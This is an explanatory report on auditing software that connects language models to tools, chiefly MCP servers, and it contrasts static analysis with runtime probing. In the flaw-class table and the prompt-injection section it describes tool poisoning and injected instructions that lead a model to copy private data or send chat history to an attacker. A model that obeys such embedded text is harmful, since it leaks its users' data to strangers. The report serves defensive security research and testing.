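# Static analysis and runtime probing for security flaws in software that connects language models to tools: what each can and cannot establish

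## Software that connects models to tools, and two ways to audit it

Language models take in text and produce text. To open a file, query a database or run a program, a model depends on other software. This software offers the model a set of tools, detects requests in the model's output to use them, and runs the corresponding code. A mistake in this software can let an outsider use someone's files, network or command line. Auditors look for such mistakes in two ways. In static analysis, they examine code, configuration or tool descriptions without running the software. In runtime probing, they run the software, send it chosen inputs and observe what happens.

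Most of the recent research concerns one standard for connecting models to tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, name function calling and ChatGPT's plugins as predecessors, and add that many of the flaws in MCP software also affect other tools. MCP is now used widely enough to make large surveys possible. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits in their July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a count of more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026.

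### One request, from the user to the handler and back

An MCP server is a program that offers tools. A tool is a function the model may call, and its handler is the code that runs when the model calls it. The host is the application, such as a coding assistant, that runs the model and passes on its tool calls. Inside the host, a separate component called a client manages the connection to each server.

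In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a small server with two tools. `write_file` writes whatever content it receives to a path in the file system. `execute_command` runs shell commands, but first checks the text of the command against a list of forbidden words such as `rm`, which deletes files. We call this the file-and-command server.

Suppose someone using a coding assistant with access to this server asks it to save a summary of the discussion as notes.txt. By then the client has sent the server a `tools/list` message, and the server has answered with a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The description explains in ordinary English what the tool does and when to use it. The schema lists the tool's arguments and their types in machine-readable form. The host puts all of this into the model's input along with the user's request. The model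 then produces a tool call instead of an answer, with the name `write_file` and two arguments, a path and the text of the summary. The host may ask the user to approve the call. If it goes ahead, the client sends it as a `tools/call` message, and the server runs the matching handler, which writes the file to disk. The handler's result, perhaps a line confirming the write, goes back through the client into the model's input, and the model either calls another tool or writes its reply.

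Most of this path is ordinary code. An auditor with the source can follow the host, the client and the handler line by line, and the word comparison in `execute_command` always gives the same verdict on the same command. The model reads the descriptions, the user's request and the results as text. If a tool fetches a web page, the text of that page enters the model's input alongside the user's request. The model then decides whether to use a tool, which one, with what arguments and in what order. None of these decisions are in the server's code. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tools, calls tools "model-controlled" for that reason.

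The maintainers also recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. They do require servers to validate every input, control access, limit the rate of calls, and sanitize outputs, but these requirements take effect only if developers implement them. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIPER-MCP* that the protocol standardizes the format of a call but does not enforce privilege boundaries or agreement between a tool's advertised behavior and its code.

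Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only the context it needs and learn nothing about other servers. An auditor who has only the server's code therefore cannot tell what else will be in the model's input when a call arrives. A server can also return the same output in more than one form, and according to the August 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap, the server's developer cannot know which form a given client will show the model.

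The July 2026 version of MCP dropped the opening handshake and the lasting session that older descriptions include, so each request now stands alone. If a server has to keep track of something between calls, such as an open browser window, it returns a handle, which is a string that the model copies into its next call. Some of the program's state therefore passes through the model as text. The maintainers advise servers with logins to check on every call whether the caller may use the handle.

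Padilla distinguishes local servers, which the host starts on the user's machine with that user's permissions, from remote servers, which listen at a web address. According to PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from the maker of a widely used web-testing tool, an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them. An attacker can therefore write a `tools/call` message by hand and send it straight to a remote server, bypassing the host, the model and any approval prompt.

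### Six classes of flaw

Flaws in this kind of software fall roughly into six classes. The right-hand column shows how each could arise on the file-and-command server.

| Class | What goes wrong | On the file-and-command server |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in a handler | A tool argument changes a dangerous operation: it adds to a shell command (command injection), leads to a file outside the intended folder (path traversal), or redirects a request that the server sends (server-side request forgery, SSRF). | `write_file` accepts a path that leads out of the project folder. |
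| Missing authentication or bad configuration | The server answers callers without checking who they are, or runs with unsafe settings. | The operator puts the server on a public address with no login. |
| Prompt injection and tool poisoning | The model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction from its user or developer; in tool poisoning, that text sits in a tool description. | The description of `write_file` tells the model to copy private data into every file. |
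| Unsafe tool chain | A sequence of tool calls has a combined effect that no single call in it produces. | A script from `write_file` contains a command that `execute_command` would reject. |
| Faulty authorization or workflow | The server knows the caller but permits an action the caller has no right to, or a step out of its proper order. | One user overwrites another user's files. |
| Change after review | The code, a description or a dependency is no longer the one that the auditors examined. | The operator empties the list of forbidden words a week after the audit. |

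Handler injection is a long-known kind of bug that now appears in MCP servers, including those of careful organizations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that those two companies, the database firm Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each repaired an SSRF flaw in an MCP server. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported all five flaws and had predicted in May that teams with no code in common would make this same mistake. By Mohiuddin's account, JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Google's flaw was less obvious. According to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Google's toolbox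 cleaned the caller's parameters, but the component that sent the requests did not safely limit redirects. Five cases from a researcher who was looking for the pattern are little evidence of how common it is, but they are hard to attribute to one careless team or one shared library.

Padilla tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% had no OAuth, the login standard that MCP supports but leaves optional. Servers without OAuth are not necessarily vulnerable, since they may use another form of login or offer only public data. Bad configuration is most damaging when combined with a second flaw. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* describes such a case in Langflow, a program for building agent applications. One component was supposed to limit Python code to a restricted set of functions, but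 the code could still reach the others. A default setting also gave a superuser's session to anyone who asked, without credentials. Together, these flaws let a stranger run commands on the machine.

Prompt injection depends on a different weakness. Hosts put tool descriptions and tool results into the same input as the user's request, and *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model may fail to tell passive data from an instruction. The paper cites an example from the security firm Invariant Labs, a tool that appeared to deliver a harmless fact of the day but sent the user's chat history to an attacker's phone number. In a case like this, the legitimate messaging tool's handler can be free of bugs and still send the data, because the model calls the tool after following an instruction in the text it read.

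Authorization flaws often come from confusing what a caller can see with what a caller can do. MCP allows a server to show callers different lists of tools, depending on their permissions. PortSwigger warns that a server may hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to information disclosure* describes a less obvious error. Langflow kept discovered tools in a shared cache, identified only by their server's display name. If two logged-in users chose the same display name, the second might receive data from the first one's server. Every line of the cache code could work as its programmer intended and the flaw would remain, because the code lacks a rule about ownership.

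The specification permits a server's tool list to change over time, including after review, and servers should notify clients that have asked for updates. Because the server sends the notice, it offers no protection once an attacker controls the server. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists the absence of any built-in check that a tool is still the one the user approved. In its example, a security team approves a server, and weeks later an attacker silently rewrites the description of a file-reading tool. The catalogue's remedies include storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved definition. This would expose a changed description, but not new handler code on a remote machine if the description stayed the same.

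### Reading the software and running it

The classes of flaw arise in different places, and an auditor's choice of method determines which of those places the audit can examine. A path traversal is visible in the handler's source code. A missing login may depend on how one operator set up one machine, and a poisoned description does harm only if a model follows it.

Static analysis of the file-and-command server would begin with the handler of `execute_command`. An auditor or automatic scanner would see that the handler checks the text of the command for forbidden words before passing it to a shell, but does not check the contents of any file the command runs. The result is a finding, a claim about what the code appears to allow. Security vendors sell automated static analysis as static application security testing (SAST).

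For runtime probing, the auditor would start the same server on an isolated machine, call `execute_command` with a harmless command that creates a marker file, and check for the file. Its presence shows that this input had this effect on this copy of the server. Vendors call this method dynamic application security testing (DAST).

A probe can reach a tool's handler directly or through a model. Padilla's framework, Corvus, contacts the server directly over the network, as an unauthenticated outsider would. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence only the natural-language text that an agent processes, so their probes are prompts, and a model has to pick the right tool and fill in the right arguments before anything reaches the handler. This second route is harder because the model may choose a similar tool instead or rewrite an argument that looks malicious. A probe that fails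 this way may therefore reflect the model's choice on that run, and the handler may still be vulnerable to someone who contacts it directly.

In LLM-driven probing, a language model writes the inputs, operates the tools or judges the outcome. VIPER-MCP, built by Sun and colleagues, uses models for all three: one writes and revises the prompts, one acts as the agent that calls the tools, and one assesses how far each attempt got. Hooks inside the running server also record whether the attacker's value reached the dangerous function, so the system does not rely only on the models' output.

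A model that reads source code is still doing static analysis until something executes, however confidently it describes what would happen. In SCAN-MCP, the system of Zha and colleagues, models match tools to handlers, propose routes by which hostile input could do damage, and sketch an attack and its expected effect, such as a new file or process, all without running the tools. Zha and colleagues call the result a "reported finding" and count it as confirmed only after a human analyst has run the tools in an isolated virtual machine and seen the predicted effect. SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings across 10,121 servers, and the analysts tested 150 of them this way.

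When a model does the static analysis, two audits of the same code can disagree. A conventional scanner with fixed rules returns the same findings every time, but models that run on a provider's machines are not guaranteed to produce identical output from one run to the next, even at the setting that minimizes randomness, as Zha and colleagues acknowledge. The analysis is still static, because neither audit observes the software running.

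The labels "static" and "dynamic" apply to individual tests, and one product may contain both kinds. Padilla classifies 13 of the test modules in Corvus as static and 21 as dynamic. VIPER-MCP first runs a static analysis of the source code, then uses the results to choose what to probe.

### Precision and the two error rates

Three measures describe how often an audit is wrong, each in a different way. In an example with 30 servers, 10 have a flaw and 20 are sound. A scanner that raises at most one finding per server flags 6 of the flawed servers and 2 of the sound ones.

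Precision, the share of findings that are real flaws, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The false positive rate, the share of sound targets that the scanner flags, is 2 out of 20, or 10%. The false negative rate, the share of flawed targets that it misses, is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

Precision depends heavily on what share of the targets have flaws. If the same scanner, with the same error rates, is run on 10 flawed servers and 200 sound ones, it still finds 6 of the flawed servers but now flags 20 sound ones, so precision falls from 75% to 23% (6 out of 26). A buyer who reads only "10% false positives" may not expect about three findings in four to be wrong. For the same reason, a precision figure measured on a collection with many flawed servers does not apply to a marketplace where most servers are sound.

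The measures also differ in what is needed to calculate them. Precision requires only checking the findings. Zha and colleagues sampled 100 servers, tried to reproduce all 150 findings on them and succeeded with 124, which gives a precision of 82.67%. The analysts could not test some of the other 26 because they lacked a login or a storage service, so an unconfirmed finding is not always false. False positive and false negative rates require knowing beforehand which targets have flaws, including among those where the scanner reported nothing. For this purpose, Sun and colleagues assembled 130 servers with known flaws and another 130 that two security experts had independently examined and judged free of the flaws in question. Nobody has this information for ten thousand servers from public marketplaces, so Zha and colleagues give no false negative rate for theirs.

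## What counts as a flaw, and what an audit can claim about it

The error rates above depend on someone having already sorted the servers into flawed and sound ones. But two competent auditors can watch the same tool behavior and disagree about whether it shows a flaw. They can also both call a server vulnerable and mean different things, because one found a suspicious line of code and the other saw a file get stolen.

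### Five claims and the evidence they need

Suppose an auditor reports that `write_file`, on the file-and-command server, has a path traversal flaw. Three terms help explain what this could mean. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, such as a tool argument. A sink is a dangerous operation that the data may reach, such as a write to disk. A sanitizer is a check or transformation between the source and the sink that is meant to make the data safe.

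| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | This code looks dangerous. | A line of code in a form known to cause trouble |
| Reachability | Untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. | A path through the code from source to sink, and a reason to think that no sanitizer on the way is adequate |
| Effect | An attack produced an effect. | A record of the input, the software version, the setup and the change that followed |
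| Rate | Attacks succeed at a certain rate. | A defined set of attacks, a count of attempts and successes, and the models and settings used |
| Absence | No attack of this class exists. | An argument that covers every input and every path, for a stated class of attack and a stated version |

A pattern claim is easy to make, and the code it flags is often harmless even when the claim is true. For example, the handler for `write_file` calls a file-writing function because the tool's purpose is to write files. Zha and colleagues examined the errors of Semgrep, a scanner that works from fixed rules, and found that it flagged dangerous functions that no attacker could reach or that the surrounding code already constrained.

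Reachability is a stronger claim, but it depends on judging whether the sanitizers work. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) shows how that judgment can fail. In its example, a web application receives an address, compares it with a pattern for permitted addresses, decodes it, and then redirects the user there. An analyser can trace this whole path and detect the check, but the check runs before decoding, so an address that passes may lead somewhere else once decoded. OpenAI cites a real 2024 case of this kind in the web framework Express. An analyser will miss such a flaw if it assumes that every sanitizer works, but assuming that none do would make it flag handlers whose checks are sound.

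An effect claim requires no knowledge of the code. If a file appears outside the project folder, the attack is possible on that copy of the server in that setup. The claim does require an oracle, the rule or instrument used to decide whether a probe succeeded. In Zha and colleagues' tests, the effect predicted in each finding served as the oracle. Without a prediction made in advance, an analyst could mistake an unrelated change on a busy machine for an effect of the attack.

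Rates matter most when a model stands between the attacker and the handler, because the same prompt may work once and fail the next time. Sun and colleagues tried 25 combinations of models on the same 130 flawed servers, with one model writing and judging the prompts and another acting as the agent. The attacks succeeded on 0 to 88 servers, depending on the combination, so a success rate depends on the attacker and the agent as well as the server.

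Most people want an audit to show that a flaw is absent, but that is the hardest claim to support. A single observed effect of the flaw refutes it, and neither an empty list of findings nor a long series of failed attacks is enough to establish it.

### Between a suspicion and a confirmed flaw

Real audits produce results that fall between these claims, and the two systems introduced earlier grade them differently. SCAN-MCP's lowest level is the candidate, a data flow or sequence of tools that has passed automatic structural checks. To pass, a sequence must start with a kind of input that an outsider could control and end with a potentially damaging operation. The higher levels are the reported finding and the confirmed finding, described earlier.

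Turning a candidate into a reported finding adds a testable prediction to the reachability claim, but no observation. The reachability claim is itself partly a hypothesis, because a model proposes the sources, sinks and flows, and the automatic checks mostly concern their type and arrangement.

VIPER-MCP uses a model to grade each attempt on a running server, from no meaningful progress, through the attacker's data reaching the sink, to full execution of the dangerous operation. While searching for a working prompt, the system counts reaching the sink as a success, even if a missing file or program on the test machine then stops the operation. Sun and colleagues applied a stricter rule to the 106 previously unknown flaws they announced, requiring an observed effect.

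Each threshold is defensible. A program missing from the test machine may well be present on a user's machine, so a strict rule discards some real flaws only because of how the test machine was set up. A looser rule can count harmless cases, because data can reach a sink with its special characters escaped, for example, so that the shell treats them as ordinary text. File permissions may also block the operation on real installations as well as in the test. Data arriving at the sink is excellent evidence that the sink can be reached, but the effect has to be inferred. Anyone who publishes a count of "exploited" servers should therefore say which threshold they used.

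### Soundness, completeness and the limits of proof

Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* defines an analyser as sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. (A sound server, by contrast, is one without flaws.) In the earlier example of 30 servers, a sound analyser would flag all 10 flawed servers, and a complete one would flag none of the other 20.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since an analyser that flags every program is sound and one that flags none is complete. Both properties must hold for every program the analyser might examine, so a good score on a test set doesn't establish either. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on its 130 flaw-free test servers, but it could still raise one on the next server.

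A vendor's claim that a tool is "sound" can mislead buyers, because the word's meaning depends on the method of analysis. According to Smaragdakis (2016), a sound static analysis typically means one that catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis means one that warns only of true bugs.

In practice, designers trade missed flaws against false alarms. When Zha and colleagues switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, the system produced 519 findings on the sampled servers instead of 150, and analysts confirmed 168 of them instead of 124. The filters had therefore removed 325 unconfirmed findings along with 44 confirmed ones. A designer might accept that loss because, as Meyer explains, programmers stop using a tool that buries its useful warnings among irrelevant ones, even though a missed error is in principle worse than a false alarm.

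Better engineering cannot remove this trade-off for all programs. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, considered sets of numbers that a program can list. He proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide for every such program whether its set has the property. The same reasoning applies to other questions about what a program does when it runs.

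To see why, suppose an analyser could always correctly answer the question "can this handler ever write outside the project folder?" For any program Q, we can build a handler that runs Q without letting it touch any files, then writes one file outside the folder if Q finishes. This handler writes outside the folder exactly when Q finishes, so the analyser could decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes.

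No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program would finish. Suppose one could, and call it the decider. Someone could then write a second program that takes any program's text and uses the decider to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. If it would, the second program runs forever, and if not, the second program stops. Given its own text, the second program would finish if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction. The decider therefore cannot exist, and neither can the perfect analyser.

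Rice's theorem concerns a program's behavior, so a scanner can still decide whether the program's text contains a call to a shell. This is why pattern claims are easy to establish. Rice also remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions. An analyser may answer correctly for many handlers and flag the rest as uncertain, which keeps it sound but causes some false alarms.

Rice's result concerns idealized programs with no limit on memory. A real machine is finite, so in principle a tester could try everything. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra worked out how long that would take for a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A tool argument that accepts a few hundred characters of text has vastly more possible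 values.

Testers can therefore only sample, and the sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He proposed reasoning from the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. In another manuscript, *EWD268*, he also inferred that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

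People do produce such proofs for some software. Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues report on an October 2025 seminar in *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, and describe sound static analysis as indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems. They add that much of industry relies on shallow analyses of syntax, and that services written in several languages, or in scripting languages such as Python, remain difficult to analyze. Many MCP servers are written in Python. Smaragdakis also warns that an analysis proved sound for a simplified version of a language is typically unsound for the full language.

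A claim that an MCP server lacks a flaw should therefore be narrow. An auditor might claim, for example, that in this version no tool argument can reach a shell without passing through a certain sanitizer, provided that the program doesn't generate code while running. Dijkstra's advice to rely on the program's text works for a claim like that, but the handler's code doesn't show which calls a model will make or whether the operator has put the server on a public address.

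### A flaw breaks a rule

All of these claims also depend on what counts as an error. Meyer gives the example of an analyser that wrongly labels some working code as unreachable. If the analyser is used to warn programmers about bad style, the mistake is a false alarm and makes the analysis incomplete. If a compiler uses the same output to delete unreachable code, the mistake makes the analysis unsound, because the compiler will remove code that the program needs.

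Whether something is a security flaw depends on purpose in the same way. Suppose `write_file` can write anywhere on the disk. This is a flaw if the developer promised to keep the model inside a project folder, but it is intended behavior if an administrator installed the server to restore backups across the whole machine. An auditor can show that the tool can write anywhere in both cases, but needs a policy stating what the software should allow, and to whom, before calling it a flaw.

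Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Under these rules, the organizations that assign CVE numbers should look for a security impact, such as an increase in an attacker's access. They should generally treat a surprising or poorly documented default setting as a vulnerability. They may decide otherwise if the setting is well documented and widely known, so documentation can change whether the same code counts as vulnerable.

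The rules for assigning CVE numbers leave much to judgment. If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, the organizations that assign the numbers should agree, but the rules don't give the same weight to a supplier's denial. An organization that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number. Anyone may dispute the result. A CVE number is therefore good evidence that an authorized organization judged something to be a flaw, but weaker evidence that everyone concerned accepts the policy behind that judgment.

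Zha and colleagues ran into this problem when they reported a flaw in a widely used browser-automation server. Its tools, used in sequence, could send a file from the user's machine to a hostile website. The vendor replied that the issue was outside the project's security scope, a position that didn't require disputing what the tools could do. About two weeks later, it changed how the server handled upload paths. Zha and colleagues treat the patch as independent evidence that such flaws matter in practice. The patch is some evidence of that, but a vendor may also tighten its software without accepting that the earlier behavior broke any promise.

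### Tools built to run any command

The hardest cases to judge are tools whose ordinary function is dangerous. Some MCP servers offer a tool that runs any shell command it receives, so an attacker who can call the tool can run commands on the machine. This clearly fits the definition of a flaw, because data flows from a source (the caller) to a sink (the shell) without a sanitizer, but running commands is also what the tool is meant to do.

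Sun and colleagues nevertheless exclude command-running tools. They regard running commands as expected behavior for such a tool, and reserve the word "vulnerability" for data flows that the developer did not intend. Zha and colleagues, by contrast, present a terminal server whose `execute_command` tool does not sanitize its input as a case study of a high-impact flaw in a single tool.

There are good reasons to exclude these tools. The developer has no obvious way to repair the handler, because a sanitizer that removed every dangerous command would also remove much of the functionality the user installed the tool for. The owner of a shell tool also learns nothing new from a report that it provides a shell. Sun and colleagues found that Cisco's MCP scanner, working from tool descriptions, often labeled legitimately powerful tools as unsafe. Such warnings lead programmers to ignore a scanner.

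The argument for counting them as flaws is that prompt injection can make the model call a tool on a stranger's behalf. Someone who installs a shell tool agrees to run commands for their own purposes, not a stranger's. The stranger can now run commands on a machine where they previously could not, and the CVE Program lists this kind of increase in access as a security impact. The handler works as designed, but its designers assumed that the tool's caller would always act for the user.

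Both groups allow for an attacker who can influence the prompts that lead to tool calls. They disagree mainly about whether giving a model a shell tool also authorizes whatever the model does with it.

An auditor can't answer that question from the server's code alone, because the answer depends on the deployment. If a user approves each command and the server runs on a disposable machine with no private data, it is hard to name a rule that an attack would break. If the host approves commands automatically on a work laptop and the model also reads incoming email, nearly every owner would say that an implicit rule forbids strangers from using the shell. An auditor with only the source can report that the tool runs any command and explain who must not be able to trigger it, but needs to know who can trigger it before calling the deployment flawed.

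In the file-and-command server, a script created with `write_file` can get around the list of forbidden words. Without that list, `execute_command` would be a tool built to run any command, which Sun and colleagues would exclude. By adding the list, a weak check, the developer revealed a policy of blocking some commands, which the tool fails to enforce. The CVE rules advise against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective, but an auditor could reasonably argue that a word list in front of a shell meets that exception.

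Because of this choice of policy, the same finding about a shell tool could count as correct in SCAN-MCP's evaluation and as a false alarm in VIPER-MCP's. Published precision figures for two scanners are therefore comparable only if the people who checked the findings used the same rule for such tools.

### Authorization and workflow

Authorization and workflow faults often lack a dangerous operation for an analyser to look for, such as a shell command. OpenAI points out that the risk in these bugs lies in assumptions built into the program about what will always be true, rather than in an untrusted value reaching a single dangerous sink. VIPER-MCP does not cover logic flaws or authentication bypasses. SCAN-MCP classifies 9,111 of its reported findings, about a third, as "broken access control", but this category includes tools with overly broad access to files, so the figure is not a count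 of missing permission checks.

A server for expense claims might have one tool that approves a claim and another that pays it. Each tool routinely changes a row in a database, as it should. The change is wrong only if, for instance, an employee approved their own claim or the claim was paid before it was approved. The database operation alone doesn't distinguish these cases from legitimate ones.

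A policy with two rules would make the faults detectable. A user may approve a claim only if they are a manager and did not submit it. The server may pay a claim only if someone has approved it and nobody has paid it yet.

With these rules, static analysis can treat the payment as an operation that needs a guard, and search for any path that reaches it without checking the claim's status. It might find that a rarely used tool for paying claims in bulk skips the check. Static analysis can examine paths that no tester would think to try, but it is less able to determine whether a check is correct, particularly if the user's role comes from a separate login service or if two payment requests can arrive at the same moment.

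A runtime tester can test the server's behavior against the same rules. The tester creates accounts for an employee and two managers, submits claims, and attempts each forbidden step. Sending these calls straight to the server is better than going through the model, which might decline to make a call and so hide a missing check. The tester should also inspect the database afterward, since a server could return an error message and make the payment anyway.

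Some of this testing can be exhaustive, which is rare. With three roles and 12 tools, there are only 36 combinations, and a tester can try each one in a given state of the server. Dijkstra's problem still applies to workflow faults, because they depend on the order of calls. Twelve tools allow 248,832 sequences of five calls, before the tester varies the arguments.

The Langflow cache described earlier shows how a written rule can help an audit. The cache identified servers by display name and ignored the user. If the policy had stated that users receive data only from servers they registered themselves, a code reviewer would have had reason to question that design, and a tester would have had reason to register two servers under the same name from two accounts and check whose data came back.

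Few projects write such rules down, so auditors often have to infer them. Inconsistencies can help. The address check in one of JPMorgan's two fetching tools suggested that the developers had intended it for both. OpenAI's auditing agent, Codex Security, takes a broader approach. It starts from a repository's architecture, trust boundaries and intended behavior, works out what a piece of code is meant to guarantee, and then tries to break that guarantee with small tests in an isolated environment. OpenAI's description includes no error rates for authorization faults or any other kind.

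A policy inferred from code can also repeat the code's mistakes. If the developers of the expense server never considered that a manager might submit a claim, the repository may contain no trace of a rule against managers approving their own claims. A model could read every file and conclude that the server works as intended. Someone who knows how the company handles its money would have to supply the missing rule.

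## Following untrusted data through source code

An auditor checking a handler for injection can usually assume that untrusted text may fill in part of a command, file path or database query, but should not change what the operation does. Taint analysis checks code against this rule by tracking whether data from an untrusted source can reach a sink without passing through an adequate sanitizer.

### From code to a graph of values

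The analyser first parses the source code and builds a graph. Each node is a value at one point in the program, such as a tool argument or the text of a command. An edge from one node to another means the second value may contain or depend on the first.

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) sets out rules for drawing these edges in MCP servers. If the program assigns a tainted value to a variable, the variable becomes tainted. The taint also follows the value when the program stores it in an object's field, reads it back, passes it to a function or returns it from one. An object assembled from several parts is tainted if any part is.

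GitHub's code analyser, CodeQL, distinguishes ordinary data flow, which follows a value only while it stays the same, from taint tracking, which also follows it through steps that change it. Finding injection flaws usually requires taint tracking, because the attacker's text tends to reach the shell inside a longer string. Tracking values across a whole program takes more time than tracking them within one function, but handlers often pass their arguments to helper functions, and an analyser that checks only the handler will miss what happens in those helpers.

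Someone also has to supply lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) describes two kinds of sanitizer. A barrier is a function whose output the analyser treats as safe for one type of flaw. A barrier guard is a function that checks whether a value is safe and returns true or false, and the analyser stops tracking the value only in the branch that runs when the check passes. Sanitizers are specific to a type of flaw because, for example, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page may not make it safe to pass to a shell.

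The condition for a finding can now be stated exactly. For a class of flaw *c*, let *S* be the set of sources, *K<sub>c</sub>* the sinks, *Z<sub>c</sub>* the sanitizers and *E* the edges that remain after the guards have cut some of them. The analyser reports a finding if and only if there is a sequence of nodes *v*<sub>0</sub>, *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>n</sub>* such that:

- *v*<sub>0</sub> is in *S* and *v<sub>n</sub>* is in *K<sub>c</sub>*;
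- for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, the edge from *v<sub>i</sub>* to *v<sub>i+1</sub>* is in *E*;
- no *v<sub>i</sub>* is in *Z<sub>c</sub>*.

One unprotected route is enough for the analysis to report a flaw. If a handler cleans a file path before reading the file, but a second route to the same read skips the cleaning, the analysis still reports the flaw. The result depends entirely on the graph and the lists, so a missing edge can hide a real flaw, and a wrongly listed sink can cause a false report.

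### Pattern matching

Pattern matching is simpler and reports a dangerous call wherever one appears, whatever data the call receives. In *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found*, the security vendor getcommit.dev describes running 14 such patterns on popular servers and checking all 862 findings by hand. Most were false positives. One "critical" finding was a call in the official Python development kit for MCP that starts a program through a shell. The program's name could only come from a fixed list of three, so a taint analyser would find no path from a source to that call and would not report it.

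The vendor's scanner also gave each project a score from 0 to 100 that rose with the number of findings. None of the eight projects that scored 100 had a critical flaw in its production code. The one server with a confirmed critical flaw scored 73.

Pattern matching needs no graph, so it can flag a dangerous call that a taint analyser has failed to connect to any source. Some products do both. Semgrep's *Taint analysis* describes a separate mode in which a rule must name sources and sinks and may name sanitizers. A reader who knows only that an auditor "ran Semgrep" therefore can't tell which kind of claim the findings support.

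### The file path in bytebot

Bytebot is an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer inside a container, an isolated environment on the host machine. It has about 11,000 stars on GitHub and offers 16 MCP tools. One of them, `computer_write_file`, takes a file's destination path and contents. Sun and colleagues found that its code inserts the path, unescaped, into shell commands that run with administrator privileges, though the tool's description does not indicate this.

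VIPER-MCP's static stage uses CodeQL with custom queries. Applied to this tool, it works as follows.

| Step | What the analyser concludes about bytebot |
|---|---|
| Mark the sources | The handler's parameters, including the path, may carry an attacker's text. |
| Mark the sinks | The handler calls `exec`, which passes text to a shell and is on the list of command-injection sinks. |
| Follow the values | The path becomes part of a command string, and that string reaches `exec`. |
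| Look for sanitizers | Nothing between the parameter and the call escapes or validates the path. |
| Report | There is a possible command injection, with a stated source, sink and list of the steps between them. |
| Identify the tool | The smallest function enclosing the source belongs to `computer_write_file`, and a second query confirms the flow. |

The third step requires taint tracking, because the command string is a different value from the path it contains. The last step is added for MCP. An ordinary taint alert gives a file and a line, so an auditor with 16 tools to check would still have to work out which tool leads to that line.

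At this point the claim is only that untrusted data can reach the call to `exec`. The alert doesn't include an input that would work or an estimate of how much damage a command with those privileges could do. Sun and colleagues later confirmed the flaw on a running copy. NVD's *CVE-2026-30631 Detail* (2026), published in July, describes it as allowing attackers to execute arbitrary code through a crafted path.

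### What static analysis does well

Static analysis can examine code that a tester has no particular reason to run. Hou and colleagues describe a text-editing server, mcp-server-text-editor, with a command for viewing files. If the path leads to a directory, the handler builds a shell command to list its contents. A tester who viewed only ordinary files would never trigger that call, but an analyser follows both the file and directory branches in the same pass.

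Static analysis is also quick to repeat. VIPER-MCP's static stage took 83 seconds per server on average. A team can run a rule-based scanner after every change, and because the same code and rules always produce the same findings, any new finding must come from a change to the code or the rules.

Many reported flaws are of the kind that taint analysis targets. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers from the NVD and GitHub issues. They classified 43 of them, or 81%, as cases of untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation, and 27 of those were command injections. The share among all flaws may differ, because researchers report what they look for and many use tools built to find injection.

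Scanners can find two other kinds of problem without a graph. They can find passwords and access tokens by searching for text in a recognizable format. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, searched 5,659 example configurations on mcp.so, a public directory of servers, and found nine GitHub tokens. They had to send a request with each token to learn that five still worked. Scanners can also compare a server's list of dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities. A match shows that the server includes a flawed version of a package, though the server may never call the flawed function.

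### Real paths that the analyser misses

Hou and colleagues tested five analysers on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers. CodeQL with its default queries found 1, Semgrep found 8, and the commercial product Snyk Code found 10. MCPScan, designed for MCP, found 11. Their own system, MCP-BiFlow, found 30. All 32 cases were vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

CodeQL did badly mainly because its default queries don't treat the arguments of MCP tools as sources, and without a source it can't find a path to any sink, however dangerous. Sun and colleagues used the same engine for VIPER-MCP, but wrote 1,232 lines of queries to describe MCP's sources, sinks and sanitizers. A poor result from an analyser may therefore reflect its configuration more than its ability to follow data.

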